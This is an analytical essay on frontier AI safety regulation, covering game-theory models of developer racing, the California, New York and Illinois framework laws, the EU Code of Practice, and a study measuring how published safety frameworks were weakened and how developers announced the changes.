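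Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give developers a reason to keep their safety practices. Suppose that A and B play the first game repeatedly, and that each keeps its practices until it sees the other loosen, then loosens forever. A developer that loosens first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping is worthwhile if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If loosening stays hidden for four rounds, however, the developer gets 4 in each of them, and keeping is worthwhile only if it values each round at least about 76% as much as the one before. Quick disclosure can therefore sustain restraint that would fail under secrecy, even with no fine.

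Askell and colleagues similarly note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. But they warn that if AI progresses very rapidly, the race may become more like a game that companies play only once. That would make cooperation least stable when the models are most dangerous.

### Whether transparency can mend a coordination failure

Some advocates of stricter regulation argue that transparency laws address the wrong problem. They say developers already know that racing is dangerous, but none can slow down alone without losing ground to the others, and publishing everyone's safety plans doesn't change this. In their view, only an outside authority that sets a common standard and can block releases that fail it would remove the pressure to race.

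Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, formalizes much of this argument. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it reduced their cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would accept the delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

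As a result, the racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, external audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before by going faster. In the model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also governed their speed.

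These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to produce the race speed he had assumed. He also treats safety spending as fixed, or imposes a higher level on every lab, so his results don't show whether disclosure would stop a lab from cutting it. If anything, they suggest that preserving safety work is worthwhile even when the race continues, though labs may offset some of the benefit by racing faster.

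The best reply to the coordination argument is that disclosure can help when coordination fails because companies don't trust or can't observe one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcomes the firms can sustain depend on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single hazard rate.

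| Hazard rate from racing | What the firms can sustain | Effect of revealing hidden progress |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | None |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | Makes pacing easier to sustain |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, even with long delays before rivals see progress | Not needed to sustain pacing |

"Pacing" here means keeping capabilities in line with safety research. In one of the paper's examples, g is ½, α is 2 and β is 1, so the hazard rate of 0.9 falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If the rival always races, the leader earns about 1.5% less by pacing than by racing, so it races. But if the rival would pace too, both firms do better by pacing. This is close to the assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do.

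Developers build models internally well before they release them, so rivals may see a firm's progress only after a delay. The firm can then speed up secretly and gain a lead before they respond. With a delay of six months and g at ½, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, pacing collapses if the delay exceeds a certain length. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside a company, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

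This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger, largely because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other and the teams in Armstrong's can't. Real developers do watch and respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, at least while progress is slow enough for them to respond.

This result supports transparency that lets rivals see each other's internal progress early enough to react. A safety framework reveals little about that progress, and a system card released with a model arrives when the delay is already over. In the middle range, firms may still race even when they can see each other's progress immediately. Disclosure makes restraint possible, but firms still need some reason to expect it of each other.

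When the hazard rate is low, the firms earn more if they all race than if they all pace themselves. They then have no coordination problem, although racing may still endanger the public. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued that the AI race is not a coordination problem. If he is right, better information about rivals would do little to slow it.

There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind and to the opponent's actions. This is some reason to think that players respond to their rivals, as they would in an assurance game, rather than relaxing safety whatever their rivals do. But the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised race, and the experiment did not test transparency.

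The coordination argument is therefore strongest for expensive commitments, such as long pauses, and for developers that see little danger in racing. It is weaker for safeguards that most developers would keep if they could see others doing the same.

### Rivals outside the law

Now suppose the law covers only A, because B is a foreign company or too small. In the first game, a law strong enough to make A keep its safeguard leaves B free to loosen, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. The law preserves one safeguard that would otherwise have been lost. But A would have received 1 without the law, so it has a reason to lobby against the law or to move. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that AI companies can generally relocate easily, and that national regulation might lead countries to compete over rules instead of making development more responsible.

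In the second game, the problem is that A can't easily see what the outsider is doing. If the outsider publishes nothing, A may put the chance that it is keeping its safeguards below 50%, and will then want to loosen its own. Making A publish more doesn't solve this, because A learns nothing new about the outsider.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of what one developer's restraint could achieve. If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's slow pace, the other two reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Partial coverage helps in this model, but most of the benefit comes from binding all three labs.

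A developer the law doesn't cover matters less if it is far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-placed team. If the lead is large enough, the leader takes full precautions. A law that covers all the developers near the frontier could therefore work reasonably well even if it misses many weaker companies. The argument that foreign competitors make state laws pointless, which OpenAI nearly made in 2025, depends on how far behind those competitors are.

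### When enforceable promises shrink

Developers also choose what to promise. A promise brings some goodwill from customers, employees and governments, but it is a disadvantage if the developer later wants to loosen it. A law that makes loosening promises more damaging for developers may therefore lead them to promise less.

Suppose that a promise earns a developer 0.3 in goodwill, and that there is a 50% chance that the developer will later be able to gain 1 by loosening it. Without the law, the developer loses 0.2 by loosening the promise quietly, so the expected loss is 0.1 and the promise is worth making. If the law raises the loss from loosening to 0.8, the expected loss is 0.4, and a cautious developer won't make the promise. If the chance of gaining from loosening were only 10%, the expected loss under the law would be 0.08, and the developer would still make the promise. The law would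 thus discourage the promises that competition is most likely to push developers to loosen, but not those they expect to keep.

Even if the developer's safety work stays the same, outsiders lose a standard for judging it, and later cuts become harder to notice.

Enforceability can also encourage developers to make promises, because a promise is more believable when breaking it would hurt the developer. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies should be willing to pay more for credible ways of showing that they intend to cooperate. In the example, the developer would make the promise if the law raised the goodwill from 0.3 to 0.5. This effect is most likely in an assurance game, where a developer benefits directly when its rivals believe it. It is less likely if customers and governments can't distinguish an enforceable promise from an ordinary one.

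A law can limit the retreat by requiring every framework to cover certain topics, though a developer can still cover them vaguely. A developer can also put its cautious promises in the document it writes for the regulator and its ambitious ones in a voluntary document. Anthropic could do this because it keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the RSP. A developer that did so would keep much of the goodwill from its ambitious promises, while the law would mainly protect the promises that were easiest for the developer to keep.

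## What the statutes bind and what they leave free

As worded, the California, New York and Illinois laws do far more to stop developers from quietly breaking their safety commitments than from openly rewriting them.

### Who must have a framework, and what goes in it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework, so a start-up below the revenue threshold can train an equally dangerous model without one.

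The framework must address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer's promises about other harms, such as damage to users' mental health, remain voluntary.

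A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Four are familiar from voluntary frameworks: capability thresholds, mitigations, a review of both before deployment or extensive internal use, and the security of unreleased model weights. The other six are the developer's use of outside assessors, national and international standards, its response to safety incidents, its internal governance, the risks of using its own models internally, and how it will update the framework.

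The law requires little of a framework beyond these ten topics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) advised members before the final votes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. By definition, a framework must also consist of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document without any protocols probably wouldn't qualify. But the law doesn't specify how low a threshold must be, how long a test must last or how strong a safeguard must be. A developer that revises its framework must still cover all ten topics, but it can weaken its promises on every one.

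### The duty to comply and the freedom to revise

The duty to comply is the part of SB 53 closest to a commitment device. As of 2026, a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, not just a promise, even if nobody is hurt and the company never lied about it.

However, this duty covers only what the framework says. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, the developer can cut the testing from four weeks to one without changing a word of the framework, and so without telling anyone. This gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

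A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature didn't define "material". It also didn't require the developer to consult anyone, wait before applying the change, or keep the old version online for comparison.

The justification doesn't have to be good. "Our main rival released a similar model without this safeguard" would satisfy the requirement if it were true. A false reason might violate the separate ban on misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. This is a modest benefit, because a developer that presents a response to competitors as a safety judgement could be sued.

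The text also appears to let a revision take effect before the developer publishes it. The 30 days run from when the developer "makes" the modification, and nothing suspends the change until publication. A court might disagree, because the same sentence requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it, which could mean that only the published version counts. But the 30-day allowance would be odd if unpublished changes had no effect.

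A developer could close this gap voluntarily. Its framework must explain how it will update the framework, so it could promise there that no weakening, including any weakening of that promise, will take effect until 90 days after publication. The duty to comply would then make it illegal for the developer to drop a safeguard before the 90 days had passed. This would make SB 53 a much stronger commitment device, which would suit a company that sincerely worried about its own future temptations.

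Voluntary policies kept outside the framework, such as Anthropic's RSP, are a harder case. The duty to comply is most naturally read as applying to the document that a developer publishes to meet the law, but the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore probably abandon a promise that appears only in the RSP, but it could not lawfully claim to be keeping it.

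### What developers must report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

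These reports give outsiders something to compare with the framework on launch day, but they are less useful after that. The framework sets out how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. And if a developer relaxes the filters around a model but leaves the model unchanged, it may not need to publish a new report. Anthropic's 2026 federal plan would close this gap.

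A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, because "deploy" means making it available to a third party. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office keeps the summaries confidential, so rivals can't use them to see the hidden progress Fudenberg and Koh warned about.

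Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Skipping a promised test is not an incident, so the developer does not have to report it as one.

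### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone isn't a defence. Still, the exception will make some cases hard to win. If a developer reads ambiguous test results optimistically and says that its model is below a threshold, the state would have to show that this was unreasonable, in a field with few settled standards.

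The state also has to learn of a violation, most likely from an employee, because a skipped safeguard can't usually be seen from outside the company. SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. A breach of the developer's own framework counts as a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

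Only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered employees. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a covered employee who reports that the company has lawfully weakened its framework isn't reporting a violation, so the law protects that employee only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which is much harder to show than a violation.

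### Penalties and the changes made before passage

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports, report incidents and tell the truth. The law gives the Attorney General no power to block a release or make a developer restore a safeguard.

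The largest fine for a single violation is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework, since $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day. The Attorney General might be able to count several violations in one episode, because the statute has no rule for counting them. Even so, a developer considering breaking its framework would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine, because being sued by California for breaking its own safety rules would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful.

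The bill was stricter earlier in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The changes included these:

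| Earlier version | Enacted version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Penalties up to $10 million | Penalties up to $1 million |
| No good-faith exception for misleading statements | Good-faith and reasonable statements exempt |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries to the state |
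| Large developers defined by revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |

Losing the audits probably mattered most. Auditors would have checked whether developers were following their frameworks, so violations could have been found without a leak. The 90% cut to the maximum penalty probably mattered less, because a higher fine would not have discouraged developers from openly rewriting their frameworks.

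### A safeguard dropped before a launch

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model for four weeks before release. In late May, with one week of testing done, the developer learns that its main rival is about to launch. It decides to release its own model on 1 June.

If the developer does so without changing the framework, it breaks the law on 1 June by failing to comply with the framework. If its system card states that the model passed all the testing in the framework, that false statement is a second violation. Leaving the biologists out of the card doesn't help much, because the card must describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Revising the framework on 5 June doesn't help either, because the old version applied when the developer released the model.

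Now suppose the developer adopts a revised framework on 31 May that requires one week of outside testing. It releases the model the next day with a system card that accurately describes what the biologists did. By 30 June it publishes the new framework and explains that a four-week delay would have left it behind its competitors. On the most natural reading of SB 53, this is lawful, even though the model, its users, the release date and the week of testing are all the same as before.

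This plan is riskiest in June, when the old framework may still be on the developer's website. The Attorney General could argue that leaving it there misled the public about how the developer manages risk. The developer would point to the 30 days the law allows and to the accurate system card. A cautious legal department would avoid the argument by publishing the revision on launch day, which would bring some bad publicity at an awkward time but wouldn't delay the launch.

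Because of SB 53, the public should learn by the end of June that the developer has weakened its testing, and why. Without the law, the developer could have cut the testing and said nothing. Whether the disclosure requirement changes the developer's decision depends on how much it minds the criticism.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. He writes that it "holds developers to safety commitments". The example suggests that California does this only until developers change those commitments.

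Americans for Responsible Innovation's more basic objection was that the bill didn't forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models. That is true, and a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a model that most experts considered reckless. It is less clear that the omission was a mistake, since a fixed standard might soon have gone out of date. But a legislature could have protected commitments without choosing the standard itself. For instance, it could have required developers to publish a weaker framework some weeks before relying on it, which would at least have prevented a company from responding to a rival's launch by dropping a safeguard the same week.

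### New York, Illinois and the EU

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that the legislature passed a first version in June 2025 and the governor then negotiated an amendment. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the earlier text with the same definitions, ten topics and 30-day rule as California's, much of it word for word. A lawyer would give the same answer to the example above in New York.

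The differences mostly concern supervision. A developer must describe its approach "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and must agree to any alternative schedule for reporting on internal use. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. But the amended act contains no whistleblower protections of its own, which makes violations harder to discover.

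The new office can also write rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The act mentions sending frameworks to the office as one possibility. The office might therefore be able to require earlier notice of changes without a new statute. It would have much more trouble justifying a minimum safety level, because this power concerns disclosure.

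Illinois went further on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive only the redacted copy.

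Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states, and for broken promises it is. The auditor could discover that the biologists had only one week, even if every employee kept quiet. But the audit measures compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. If the developer revised its framework on 31 May, the auditor would have nothing to object to. An annual audit may also arrive many months after the launch. (Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people and add a $100 million computing-cost test, but the amended New York act uses 50 people and has no cost test.)

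The EU Code of Practice works differently because the law behind it, the AI Act, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes its own framework and its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to proceed with a model only if the risks meet them. When it updates the framework, it must include a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

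| | Notice of changes | Minimum substance | Maximum penalty | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public, within 30 days, with a justification | Ten topics; no safety level | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York | Same as California | Same topics, described "in detail" | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None required |
| Illinois (framework and audit duties from 2028) | Same as California | Same topics as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Annual compliance audit |
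| EU Code | To the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog | Proceed only if risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria; the AI Act requires mitigation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; AI Office oversight |

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the European penalty is much larger than the American ones. The European Commission can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in the example cut its outside testing, it would have to persuade the AI Office that it was still assessing and mitigating the risk properly. The developer could lower its criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Office could ask whether the new criteria still satisfied the Act.

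The public may see less under the Code than under the state laws, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The EU relies more on informing its regulator, while the American states rely more on informing outsiders such as journalists and rivals. The Code is therefore stronger than the state laws if the AI Office is willing to confront a large developer, but weaker if it isn't, because outsiders may never learn what changed. A developer that operates in both places faces both kinds of pressure, and its American notice could alert people in Europe.

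### How durable the state laws are

A law is less useful as a commitment device if it can be removed when complying becomes burdensome. A state legislature could repeal its own law, but the greater threat to all three laws is federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for companies that do secret government work.

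After a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow legislation, but it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York finalized its law and Illinois enacted its own after the order, so the threat evidently wasn't decisive for them. Michigan also has a frontier AI bill, which CSIS lists among those built around publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

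The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt these laws since December 2025. If EPIC is right, developers who want the state laws gone need Congress to act.

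On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would give developers duties similar to those in the state laws it would displace. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would have to review their frameworks at least annually and publish material modifications within 30 days.

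Replacing the state laws with this draft would therefore change little for the developer that cut its biological testing, because it could still revise first and explain later. Pre-emption would matter more for what states do differently or might do next. For example, Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal regime only if that regime requires independent audits substantially equivalent to Illinois's own or stricter. Congress could remove that condition, and could also prevent California from adding a waiting period if the 30-day rule proved too weak.

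Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption of state laws. That seems right if states will keep improving their laws, but is less clear if most will copy California. A national law would at least cover developers with no connection to the three states, although few leading developers could avoid all three.

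As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a law that overrides the three state acts, and the Congress elected in November may have difficulty passing one. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that some members want heavy regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees an opening for a modest federal law, but this disagreement could just as easily produce a stalemate, which would leave the state laws in force.

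Developers planning for 2028 can't be sure which outcome they will get. A company that expects Congress to replace Illinois's audits before they begin has less reason to prepare for them. The overlap between the state laws offers some protection against repeal. A developer that persuaded California to repeal SB 53 would still have to publish and justify its revisions under New York's law, and only Congress could release it from all three laws at once.

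## Studies that measure how published frameworks changed

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its safety framework, but the justification doesn't have to list what changed. So whether readers learn that a commitment was weakened depends on how the developer describes the revision. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks with the developers' accounts of the changes. The study provides the most detailed evidence on how written commitments have changed, and it includes a few revisions made after SB 53 took effect.

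### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one, along with anything the developers had said about each revision. Five of the developers had never revised their frameworks. The other seven had made nineteen revisions by July 2026, and Zhu traced twelve of these commitment by commitment. For eight of those twelve revisions, the developer had published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. The other four were by xAI, which published none. Of the seven revisions Zhu did not trace this way, five were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

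A commitment here is any statement of what the developer will do, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu matched each commitment with its counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments with no counterpart in the older version counted as additions. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Zhu identified 710 commitments across the twelve revisions.

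For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the account shows that this commitment moved in this direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or commitments of that kind, but not how it changed. If the account doesn't mention it even in general terms, the change is silent. These are examples of each:

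| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Developer's account | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Don't release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Changelog states the change | Announced |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Blog post says thresholds were "sharpened" | Partly announced |
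| OpenAI, April 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | None of twelve changelog items mentions it | Silent |

The DeepMind example concerns a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold no longer includes the "2x" figure, and its wording changed from a model that "can or has been used" for this purpose to one that "has been used". On a literal reading, a model now reaches the threshold only after it has sped up research, which may matter more than the removal of the figure.

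If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent, then:

- strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient silent revision rate = S / M

OpenAI's framework, for example, had 41 commitments before its April 2025 revision. Zhu found 42 material changes in the revision. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened 2 and added 10. It announced 18 of these changes in its changelog, partly announced 14 and omitted 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

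### What developers changed and what they announced

The eight revisions with a published account contain 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 36% of these changes, partly announced 34%, and did not announce 30%. A change is partly announced when, for example, a changelog mentions that requirements became less prescriptive but does not identify which ones. The share of silent changes is 64% on the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and 30% on the lenient reading, which does not. If each section of a framework counts once, instead of each commitment, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

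Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. No single company accounts for this result, since the share stays between 67% and 78% when any one of them is left out.

However, the 75% excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, about 48% of all material changes were weakenings, and the frameworks look rewritten more than weakened. It isn't clear which figure is fairer, because a new commitment might be worth more than the one it replaced, or it might be padding. A single revision by Meta accounts for 57 of the additions. Zhu's method also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often.

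Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings had the larger silent share in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). So developers mentioned the general area of a change about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide the weakenings. The employees who write changelogs may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

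Longer explanations didn't do much to reduce silent changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of the 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, although eight revisions are too few to be confident of this.

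These rates leave out xAI's four revisions because there was no account to compare them with. Those revisions contain 88 material changes. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71%.

Some developers also changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such files. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's description of the models it covered. The framework had covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, and now covered only those that would exceed them.

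### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu also compared the revisions published before SB 53 took effect with those published after. These are the eight with an account:

| Revision | Published | Silent (strict) | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 57% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 75% | 74% |
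| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 86% | 69% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 67% | 93% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 67% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 48% | 38% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 71% | 73% |

On the strict reading, 60% of material changes overall were silent before the law took effect and 67% were silent after. On the lenient reading, the rate rose from 23% to 35%. The share of weakenings, which Zhu calculated across all twelve revisions, fell from 78% to 72%. The data don't support the conclusion that the law made developers slightly more secretive, or that it made them slightly less inclined to weaken their commitments.

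One problem is that the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an account both before and after. Their combined strict rate barely moved, from 61% to 63%, but Anthropic's rose by 11 points and Google DeepMind's fell by 27. The same problem affects the share of weakenings, which fell by six points overall but rose from 74% to 78% among the three companies that revised their frameworks in both periods (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI). The overall fall therefore reflects which companies revised their frameworks, not a change in how the same companies behaved.

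The 392 changes also amount to far fewer than 392 independent observations. The same people write a whole revision and its changelog, so changes within a revision tend to resemble each other. The effective sample is closer to three revisions before the law and five after. The strict rates range from 56% to 75% in the earlier revisions and from 48% to 86% in the later ones, so one more revision in either group could easily erase or double the seven-point gap.

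The date is also an imprecise dividing line, because developers knew about SB 53 from September 2025 and could prepare for it, and the EU Code of Practice gave some of them another reason to revise. The law's 30-day justification duty may not have applied to Anthropic's February revision, which changed the RSP rather than the document Anthropic offers for compliance. The comparison also leaves out the most and least open cases. Anthropic published four of its five redlined revisions after 1 January 2026, while xAI published a revision on 30 June with 44 material changes, and Zhu found no account of them.

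Zhu's data are evidence against the most hopeful view of the law, that the duty to justify changes led developers to announce nearly all of them. Even five revisions would probably have shown an effect that large. But they may be too few to show a modest improvement or decline.

One of Microsoft's changes suggests that a law can sometimes lower a voluntary standard. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review once a year. The commitment was minor, and Microsoft cited regulation rather than competition, but a company whose voluntary promises exceed the legal minimum may come to treat the minimum as enough.

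### How reliable the coding is

Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, so no second person checked the judgements independently. Having Claude assess Anthropic's revisions is a little awkward, although the results are not favourable to Anthropic.

The models mostly agreed about which changes were material and which way they went, but agreed less about whether the developer had announced them. On a sample of fifty commitments, two Claude models that had not done the earlier coding reached only 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is agreement no better than chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced. This had a limited effect on the strict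 rate, which was 58% for that sample under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the models'.

The lenient rate is much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote, even though it sounds more dramatic.

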